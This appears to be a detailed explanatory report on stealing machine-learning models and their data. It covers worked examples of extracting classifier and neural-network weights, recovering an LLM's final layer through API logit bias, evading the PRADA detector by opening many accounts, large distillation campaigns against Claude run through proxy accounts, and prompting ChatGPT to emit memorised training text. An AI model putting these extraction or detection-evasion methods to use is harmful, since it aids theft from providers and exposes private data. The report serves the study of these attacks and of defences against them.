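Suppose a smaller fraud classifier takes as inputs the payment's size as a multiple of the customer's usual payment (x₁) and the number of payments in the past hour (x₂). The attacker sends three payments to find the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b.

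| x₁ | x₂ | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1192 | −2.0 | w₁ + w₂ + b = −2.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2315 | −1.2 | 3w₁ + w₂ + b = −1.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4502 | −0.2 | w₁ + 4w₂ + b = −0.2 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2w₁ = 0.8, so w₁ = 0.4. Subtracting it from the third gives 3w₂ = 1.8, so w₂ = 0.6, and b must then be −3. The queries only need to be independent. If x₂ had also been 1 in the third payment, the attacker could not have separated w₂ from b.

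The attacker can now plan without contacting the bank again. If the bank blocks payments whose fraud probability is above 0.5, the second payment in an hour will go through as long as it is less than 4.5 times the customer's usual amount.

Tramèr and colleagues copied a range of such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service. The largest of these attacks took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, and cost 15 cents. The copy matched the original on every input they tested. The price of copying a model depends on the number of parameters, not the amount of training data, so a model that was expensive to train can be very cheap to copy.

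Decision trees, which sort inputs through a chain of tests such as "is the amount over 50?", need a different method because their outputs don't vary smoothly. All inputs that reach the same endpoint of the tree get the same answer and confidence score, so the score identifies the endpoint. The attacker changes one input at a time and notes where the score changes to reconstruct the tests. On the BigML service, this attack copied a credit-scoring tree with 26 endpoints in 1,150 queries.

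For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, the equations were no longer linear, so the team had to fit a copy to the returned probabilities by repeated adjustment. With 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. The distinction between recovering parameters and training a substitute is less clear here, because a close fit doesn't guarantee that the parameters are right.

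### Returning less information

These attacks rely on precise probabilities, so an obvious defence is to round them. In the example above, rounding to two decimal places would give 0.12, 0.23 and 0.45. The attacker would then calculate weights of 0.39 and 0.60 and a constant of −2.98, which are almost as accurate. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places had no effect on their attacks on models with several categories. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they were still far more effective than attacks that used only the final decisions.

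A service can go further and return only "fraudulent" or "legitimate". The attacker can still search for the point where the decision changes. With one payment in the past hour, the example classifier starts blocking at 6 times the usual amount, and with two payments at 4.5 times. From these two thresholds, the attacker can work out that w₁, w₂ and b are in the proportions 1 : 1.5 : −7.5, but not their overall scale, because doubling all three numbers changes the probabilities but none of the decisions. Each query halves the range in which a threshold can lie, so finding it to one part in a thousand takes about ten queries.

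When Tramèr and colleagues tried a 2005 method of this kind, it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving but still cheap. Neural networks took more queries, an average of 108,200 per network to reach 99.16% agreement on test data. The team doubted that a larger attack would cost less than paying for the service.

Limits on outputs do much less to stop an attacker who only wants a substitute. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) found that giving the attacker full probabilities instead of decisions made almost no difference to how often the substitute agreed with the original, but did help the attacker use the substitute to design inputs that would also fool the original. In *ES Attack* (2020), rounding the probabilities lowered the accuracy of copied image classifiers by less than one percentage point on three datasets and raised it on a fourth.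 Returning only the highest probabilities lowered accuracy more on one dataset, from 80.8% to 69.6%. Some services instead distort the probabilities while keeping the top answer correct. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that an attacker can defeat this by using only the top answer.

### Exact copies of neural networks

Since 2020, cryptographers have treated exact extraction much like breaking a cipher. Most of their work concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If the attacker moves the input steadily in one direction, the network's output follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, and then bends. The size of the bend reveals the neuron's weights.

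Take a network with a single neuron, f(x₁, x₂) = 2 × max(0, 3x₁ − x₂), at the input (1, 3), where the neuron is just about to switch on. The attacker chooses a direction Δ, takes a tiny step ε each way and calculates

[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε.

This is 6 for a step in x₁ alone and 2 for a step in x₂ alone, so the weight on x₁ is three times the size of the weight on x₂. For a step in both at once it is 4. It would have been 8 if the weights had the same sign, so they must have opposite signs. The attacker now knows that the weights are proportional to either (3, −1) or (−3, 1), and can tell which by checking on which side of the bend the output stays flat. Deeper networks need more elaborate tests for the sign. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

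Nearly all of these attacks required the attacker to know how many layers the network had and how many neurons were in each. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. Their program tries one neuron for a layer, then two, and so on, checking each time for signs that the number is right. For example, if the number is too high, the weights it calculates for the next layer end in zeros, one for each surplus neuron. On a network with hidden layers of 20, 10 and 10 neurons, the faster version of the attack took 18.7 seconds, compared with 17.3 seconds for the 2020 attack with the layout supplied. Copying the largest network they timed, which recognises handwritten digits and has about 55,000 parameters, took 44 minutes. Keeping the layout secret therefore seems to offer little protection, at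 least for networks of this type.

The attack needs the network's raw numerical outputs. Exact extraction from decisions alone is much harder. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt networks by combining bend-finding with training on the originals' decisions. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs for two small artificial networks, but on only 56% and 58% for two networks that classify photographs into ten categories. Several steps of the attack also used information an outsider would not have, including the original's internal values and true weights. High agreement is poor evidence that an attacker has recovered the parameters, because when the team stopped the search for signs from using the true weights, it got more of the signs wrong, yet the finished copies still agreed with the originals on most inputs.

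Researchers are also extending exact extraction to other network designs. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), for instance, deals with convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. But a network with 55,000 parameters is far smaller than a language model with billions.

### The last layer of a language model

Size is not the only thing that makes language models hard to attack this way. They take tokens as input, so an attacker can't change the input by tiny amounts to find where the output's slope changes. They also contain components that the ReLU attacks can't handle, and commercial services return their outputs with limited precision. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) got around these problems by targeting only the last layer.

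To choose the next token, a language model first turns the text so far into an internal vector of h numbers, where h is the model's width. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every token. A final formula converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. One version of LLaMA, whose details are public, has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

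Consider a toy model with four tokens and a width of 2, in which the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts that produce the internal vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1) give these lists of scores:

(1, 2, 3, 0), (3, 1, 4, 5) and (2, −1, 1, 5).

The attacker sees only the scores, but can work out that the third list is the second minus the first. Every further list will also be a combination of the first two, because only two internal numbers lie behind it. The number of independent lists, called the rank, is therefore the width. In general, if the lists from n prompts form the columns of a matrix Q, and the internal vectors form the columns of H, then

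Q = W H, so rank(Q) ≤ h,

and the two are almost always equal once n exceeds h.

Rounding errors make real lists slightly independent even when they shouldn't be, so the attacker calculates the singular values of Q, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. The first h values are large and the rest are close to zero, so the position of the sharpest drop gives the width. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, this method gave 2,047. It was clearly wrong for only one of six open models, GPT-2 Small, where it gave 757 instead of 768. That model turned out to use only 757 directions at normal numerical precision.

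The same calculation almost recovers the matrix W itself. It factors Q as U Σ Vᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and U Σ equals W G for some unknown h × h matrix G. No number of queries can determine G completely, because a model with the matrix W G and internal vectors G⁻¹g gives exactly the same scores as one with W and g.

Commercial services didn't return full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias B to the scores of chosen tokens. A large bias pushes any token i into the top five, next to the token R that was already the most likely. If y stands for the returned log-probabilities and z for the original scores, then

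z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

The attacker can learn four scores per query this way and work through the whole vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of OpenAI's models, with the company's permission.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
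| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The team recovered the matrix only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. The widths of two other models remain unpublished at OpenAI's request.

This was the first time anyone had extracted precise parameters from a commercial language model, but the matrix is only a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is under 2% of the total, and in the 65-billion-parameter version the share is 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it, so anyone who wants all the weights of a large model would do better to steal the file. They also saw no immediate practical use for the matrix. The model's width is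 probably more useful to a competitor, because it gives a rough idea of the model's total size.

OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. One option was to forbid customers from combining biases with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it. An attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and infer the token's score from the bias required. Removing the bias option would block these attacks, but some customers use it to control what the model writes.

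### Unnatural spacing between queries

A service can also look for suspicious customers without changing its answers. Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA, a detector that examines the distances between a customer's queries rather than the content of each query. For each new query, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest earlier query that received the same answer. It keeps only some of the earlier queries to save memory. Once it has about 100 distances, it discards extreme values and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Values near 1 mean that the distances closely follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm if the number falls below a chosen threshold.

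The method assumes that the distances between an honest customer's queries roughly follow a normal distribution, as they do for points scattered at random in a box. Attackers of the time typically started with a few real images and altered each one by a fixed amount to see how the answer changed. This produces many nearly identical distances, which appear as a spike in the distribution.

On a model that recognises handwritten digits, PRADA detected two such attacks after 120 to 140 queries, with no false alarms. The attackers had sent 100 real images by then. In the more effective attack, a substitute trained on those images alone agreed with the original model on 83% of test images, compared with 98% after 102,400 queries. Early detection would therefore have limited how closely the attacker could copy the model, but would not have prevented copying altogether.

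The assumption about honest customers was less reliable for a model that recognises traffic signs. A threshold of 0.87 caused no false alarms but missed one of the four attacks. Raising it to 0.94 caught that attack but also caused many false alarms for a simulated car that sent 30 pictures of each sign as it approached. Pictures of the same sign are close together and pictures of different signs are far apart, so the distances don't form a bell curve. PRADA relies on a general fact about random points and doesn't use knowledge of how people use a particular service. A rule that allowed for approaching cameras might have prevented these alarms, but an attacker could then disguise queries as pictures from an approaching car.

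Juuti and colleagues also considered an adaptive attacker who adds dummy queries to fill out the bell curve. They estimated that this would take 3 to 10 dummy queries for every useful one. The real number may be higher, because they simulated only the distances and failed when they tried to create images at the right distances. Later attackers didn't need dummy queries. *ES Attack* generated its queries from random noise, and PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 that the researchers checked. *D-ADD* likewise concludes that PRADA suits attacks that mix real images with altered ones, but not malicious queries in general.

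PRADA would not have detected the equation-solving attack on logistic regression either. The attack usually finishes before PRADA has enough distances to test, and it can use random inputs, which Juuti and colleagues counted as benign in their trials.

PRADA examines each customer separately, so the simplest way to evade it is to open more accounts. An attacker who spread 1,600 queries evenly over 17 accounts would stay below 100 on each, so PRADA would never run its test. A provider could pool all its customers' queries, but Carlini and colleagues warn that keeping such a record creates serious privacy risks.

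## Copying Claude and other models by mass querying

Attackers can't yet work out all the weights of a large language model from its answers, but a competitor may not need them. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", and anyone who can query the teacher can collect its outputs. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces the technique to 2006, when Rich Caruana's team trained a small classifier on labels from a larger one. In 2019, researchers distilled a language model into one that was 40% smaller and kept 97% of the original's performance. Distillation is usually harmless. Developers routinely use it to make cheap versions of their own models, and in October 2024 OpenAI published instructions for customers on distilling its models through its own service.

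The dispute is about competitors who copy a model by mass querying, secretly and against the provider's terms. Most of the evidence concerns Claude because its American developer, Anthropic, has published the most detailed accounts of such campaigns.

### Why reasoning traces are valuable

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. Commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open language model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the word now usually means training on text a stronger model wrote. The student learns to predict the teacher's response to a prompt, token by token.

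A reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer, makes copying much easier. If the prompt asks for 17 × 24, a student model trained only on "408" has to learn to produce the answer in one step. If the example also contains 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, every step follows easily from the text before it, and the student can apply the same steps to other numbers. In a long programming task, a trace may also show how the teacher model divides up the problem, uses a tool or corrects a mistake. Anthropic calls traces "the most valuable kind of data" for distillers in a post quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer show customers their models' full reasoning.

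Besides writing answers for the student to imitate, a strong teacher model can supply suitable tasks for reinforcement learning and reliably mark the student's attempts. Training then strengthens whatever earns high marks. The teacher can also clean up training data from other sources. Counts of exchanges (each a request and its reply) combine all these uses, so they are only a rough guide to how much a student learned.

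### Sixteen million exchanges

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI developers, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The evidence included metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, such as the sender's network address.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought | Evidence specific to the company |
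|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched public product plans |

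Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The companies got around this through proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts elsewhere and resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, fewer than many honest programmers would make.

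Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new version of Claude came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch is weak evidence of who was responsible, because any heavy user might want the latest model. The metadata and the match with MiniMax's product plans are stronger evidence. Anthropic also says other companies saw the same groups on their own services, but it doesn't specify which campaigns this applies to. It describes the metadata without publishing it, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's interpretation.

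According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three companies had responded by publication. China rejects the allegations. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks that month, and Lawfare mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that used 100,000 queries.

### The campaigns of summer 2026

In an April memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He added that the resulting models do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In June, Anthropic told two US senators that the technology company Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts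 between 22 April and 5 June, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*.

The much larger figure of 151 million comes from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). The report covers seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five. The counts cover different periods, so the last column converts each to a daily average, assuming that "between May and July" means all three months.

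| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even if all 28.8 million earlier exchanges fell within the later period, about 122 million would remain for the eight weeks from 6 June, an average of 2.2 million a day. This is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports, but it doesn't rule out an error in attribution, because Anthropic produced all the figures. Attribution is also difficult when several companies use the same proxy services.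 Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as the work of its Kimi model. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers who used certain programming tools. Xiaomi instead saved its customers' conversations and later ran them through Claude. Customers' names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords reached Anthropic, an American company, probably without the customers' knowledge. Anthropic can describe these documents, which also shows how closely it can inspect what customers send.

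On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies believe that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

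The advisory supports Anthropic's account but is only partly independent of it, since some details, such as MiniMax's switch within 24 hours, had already appeared in Anthropic's February post. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

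### How honest customers behave

The average account in Alibaba's campaign at its peak sent at most about 860 requests a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Each request might look normal, but few people send requests at that rate day and night. The agencies therefore advise providers to look at how accounts behave. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs they recommend. Each sign depends on an assumption about honest customers, some of whom could plausibly be exceptions.

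| Sign of copying | Assumption about honest customers | Possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use with no idle periods | People sleep and take breaks | Software that runs overnight |
| A new subscription that quickly reaches its maximum use | People try a service before relying on it | A firm moving a finished product from another provider |
| One person's subscription with a company's volume of requests | One person can use only so many answers | A programmer running many agents |
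| Coordinated behaviour across accounts | Unrelated customers act independently | A class doing the same assignment |
| Sudden changes in identifying metadata | Customers mostly keep the same devices and networks | A company changing its network supplier |

These assumptions are a simple domain model of how people use a commercial service. A provider can write them down without having seen a distillation campaign, and can apply them to prompts on any subject. They are much weaker than a physical law or the rule that nobody can use a card before its issue date. An honest customer can violate any of them, so a violation is a reason to investigate rather than proof of copying.

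In an example prompt from Anthropic's February post, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights based on real data. Thousands of businesses might want that, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts together send variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all seeking the same narrow ability.

Identical wording from many accounts can suggest coordinated copying, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a service has a million active accounts and one customer in 100,000 would happen to use a particular wording on a given day. The provider should expect about ten accounts to send it that day. If 300 do, coincidence is not a credible explanation, but there may be an innocent common cause, such as a popular template or an app that adds the same instructions to every request. To distinguish this from coordinated copying,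 the provider needs further evidence, such as shared payment cards or accounts that start and stop together. Customers of the same app would normally pay separately and work at different times.

Opening more accounts was enough to evade PRADA, but it can backfire here, because each extra account may give another clue to a provider that links them. But linking accounts raises the privacy problem that Carlini and colleagues identified. The agencies also want companies to share network addresses, query volumes and timing patterns with one another, because a campaign spread across several services may look small on each.

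An adaptive attacker can read the same advisory and imitate an honest customer, for example by having accounts start slowly and go idle at night. But an account that is idle for eight hours a day sends only two thirds as many queries at the same rate, so the attacker needs 50% more accounts to collect the same amount of data. Behavioural rules can therefore make copying more expensive even when attackers know them, provided that new accounts cost something.

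### Anthropic's October defences

On 12 October, Anthropic reported that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens from Claude than before. It attributed the drop to several defences that work in different ways.

Some defences restrict what customers can do with protected reasoning traces. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that, for Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use a trace. Anthropic also prevents older models with weaker protection from reading traces written by recent ones. With two other recent models, API accounts (which let a customer's software send requests) opened since 31 August cannot change certain earlier parts of a conversation. These rules apply whether or not a customer seems suspicious, so they require less knowledge of customers than the signs in the advisory do, and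 an attacker can't get around them just by behaving more naturally. But they protect only the traces, so a distiller can still collect final answers.

Another defence is a two-stage classifier that flags requests aimed at revealing a model's reasoning. Anthropic had people inside and outside the company try to defeat it, then fixed the weaknesses they found. The press accounts do not explain how the stages divide the work. In such designs, a fast check usually examines every request and sends suspicious ones to a slower, more thorough check. If the fast check flags 2% of harmless requests and the thorough one then flags 5% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%. But if each stage catches 95% of the attacks that reach it, the pair catches only about 90%.

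According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic says its classifier's actual false-positive rate is below 0.1% and compares the classifier's robustness to that of the safeguards against helping people build biological weapons. Readers can't tell from either claim how many attacks get through.

Finally, Anthropic links accounts by their wording, payment methods and timing. In its September report, it says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of a campaign's start. Speed matters because Alibaba, at its peak rate, could make 250,000 exchanges in two hours, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Bans may only move the traffic to other accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts,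 Alibaba quickly switched to another.

The reported reduction covers a wide range. If the Alibaba campaign at its peak had yielded 3 million useful traces a day, a 90% reduction would leave 300,000 a day and a 99% reduction would leave 30,000. At 300,000 a day, a distiller could still collect 27 million traces in 90 days, more than all the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

The published reduction may also be overstated, because Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers used to take 100 traces, of which Anthropic noticed 90. If it now notices nine, the measured reduction is 90%. But if the remaining distillers hide better and Anthropic notices only half of what they take, they are taking 18 traces and the true reduction is 82%, which is still large. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the results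 come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

### Costs to honest customers

If errors fell evenly, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would block up to 100 requests a day for a business that sends 100,000 harmless ones. Errors probably fall unevenly, because some customers, such as a company that builds tutoring software, may have good reasons to ask for detailed working. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive for attackers, so an honest customer may pay for a request that produced no answer. Some developers also had to change their software to comply with the new restrictions on conversations.

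Anthropic has lost revenue as well, and says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. This suggests that it takes the problem seriously, although it also has a commercial interest in keeping competitors from copying its models.

The agencies also recommend that providers secretly give suspected distillers worse training material, for example by shortening the reasoning, varying the style or sending the requests to a weaker model. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) developed a more precise method in *Antidistillation Sampling*. They poison the training data by changing the probabilities from which the model picks each next token, so that its reasoning traces become much less useful to a student model, while trying to preserve the model's own performance.

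Secrecy is useful because a distiller who notices the change can switch accounts. According to the agencies, Chinese companies already test the quality of responses for signs of such countermeasures. But secrecy also prevents an honest customer from noticing and correcting a mistake. A firm that sends many requests can look like a distiller and, as SecureWorld notes, may now wonder whether its answers have become worse without warning. The agencies recommend telling AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes to a model, but a provider can only do this if it knows who they are. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* reports that Anthropic initially hid the anti-distillation safeguards in Claude Fable 5, then made them visible after developers protested.

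### Harvesting outside the provider's view

Strong defences on one model may send distillers elsewhere. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of its Fable model, gave up because the safeguards got in the way, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because Zhipu's staff considered their safeguards weaker. The October figures cover only Anthropic's platform, so they can't show whether harvesting fell overall or moved to other providers.

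Companies can also buy existing conversations with Claude from proxy services and other intermediaries, some of which save their users' exchanges and sell them. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime used such transcripts, and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training. That is plausible, though a reseller might also offer only those models because customers in China can't easily get them elsewhere.

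Conversations bought from an intermediary are a serious problem for defences based on customer behaviour, because the prompts came from unconnected people with real questions, working at normal hours on varied subjects. If the intermediary sent their requests through separate accounts, the provider may see only signs of unauthorised resale. If the intermediary is a legitimate app with permission to use Claude, the provider may see nothing unusual before the logs are sold. Hiding the model's full reasoning makes the logs less useful, but they still contain the final answers. Contracts with intermediaries and audits of them might be more effective against this than any classifier.

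### How much distillation explains

Anthropic and the US agencies consider distillation a major reason for China's rapid progress in AI. Lambert, writing just after the February announcement, thought it was useful but not crucial. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens of example answers, and he thought a tenfold increase would be reasonable, so he considered the two companies' total enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

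The later counts weaken the part of this argument that depends on volume. Under Lambert's assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times the Olmo 3 set. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its February total. But nobody outside these companies knows how much of this material they used for training. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

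Lambert's other objections don't depend on volume. Adding a stronger model's answers to the training data sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons that researchers can't easily predict. Reinforcement learning, which he considers essential for the best models, requires the student to generate its own attempts. Generating them takes most of the computation, and a teacher's answers can't replace them.

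A teacher can still help with the rest of the process. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build environments for reinforcement learning, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks and judge models' outputs. In February, Lambert doubted that DeepSeek could have used Claude to grade outputs during live training, because DeepSeek had spread its access across so many accounts. He did not have the evidence about Alibaba and Zhipu then. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, argues that the benefits compound, because a company can use a better model to develop the next one.

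The disagreement affects policy on chip exports. Anthropic supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and argues that the Chinese companies' progress gives a false impression that the restrictions have failed. Lambert sees distillation partly as a way around a chip shortage, since a company can pay to generate its training data on another provider's computers. He believes limiting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation, which he thinks is almost impossible to prevent while providers sell access to their best models.

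Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its September report gives no figures for those experiments. Comparing the same model trained with and without the harvested exchanges would provide more direct evidence. Only the accused companies have the material to do this, and none has published such results.

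## Recovering training data from a finished model

A model's answers can contain pieces of its training text, some of which may be private or under copyright. An attacker can recover this text through queries with only a customer's access, without breaking into the developer's computers to copy the dataset. Kiribuchi and colleagues call this data extraction. They list it separately from membership inference and from model inversion, which typically produces a rough likeness of training examples, such as a recognisable face.

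### Why models memorise text

Training raises the probability that a language model gives to the token that actually comes next. For a passage of n tokens, training tries to reduce the loss

L = −log [p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)].

The loss reaches zero only when the model gives every correct next token a probability of 1, which means it can recite the passage. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that memorising everything would therefore be the best possible solution to the training task. Learning general patterns usually reduces the loss more efficiently because each pattern helps with many passages. But no general pattern predicts the digits after "my phone number is", so the model can only predict them better by storing them.

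Each repetition of a passage in training adjusts the weights further towards reproducing it, and a larger model has more capacity to store such passages. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that memorisation grows log-linearly with model size, the number of copies and the length of the prompt, so each tenfold increase in one of these adds roughly the same amount of memorisation.

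Removing duplicates doesn't always reduce how much training data can be extracted, however. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, generated a billion tokens from each of several open models. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model produced 811,000 different 50-token strings from its training data, and the 6.9-billion-parameter version produced 1.28 million. The versions trained on deduplicated data produced slightly more, 838,000 and 1.31 million, possibly because different documents can still share passages.

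### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

The 2020 study of GPT-2 generated a large amount of text and selected samples to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than a second model did. More than 600 of the 1,800 candidates were word-for-word training text, which OpenAI helped to confirm. One contained a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. The verified text was only about 0.00001% of the training data, but checking by hand limited how much the team could find.

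In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tried to extract training data from ChatGPT. At first it seemed to have memorised almost nothing, because post-training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. They then found a type of prompt that made ChatGPT abandon its chatbot style and produce training text about 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 examples for $200.

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the team compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of public web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. To choose this length, they looked for accidental overlaps between the training data of open models and news articles written later. Apart from quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that length to be safe.

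### Whole books

Recent studies have focused on books, partly because copyright lawsuits may depend on whether a model contains copies of them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this test every ten characters to the end of the book.

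A passage counted as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which is a high bar. A model that gave each of 50 correct tokens a 90% chance would meet it, with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, but at 80% per token the probability would be only about 0.001%.

The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles on which all three models had trained. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how much of two other books lay in passages with a probability of at least 1%.

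| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The two Llama models are similar in size, so other training choices must matter too. Popular books were often the most heavily memorised, probably because other websites quote or copy them. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and chapter headings inserted by the program, Llama 3.1 70B regenerated almost the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

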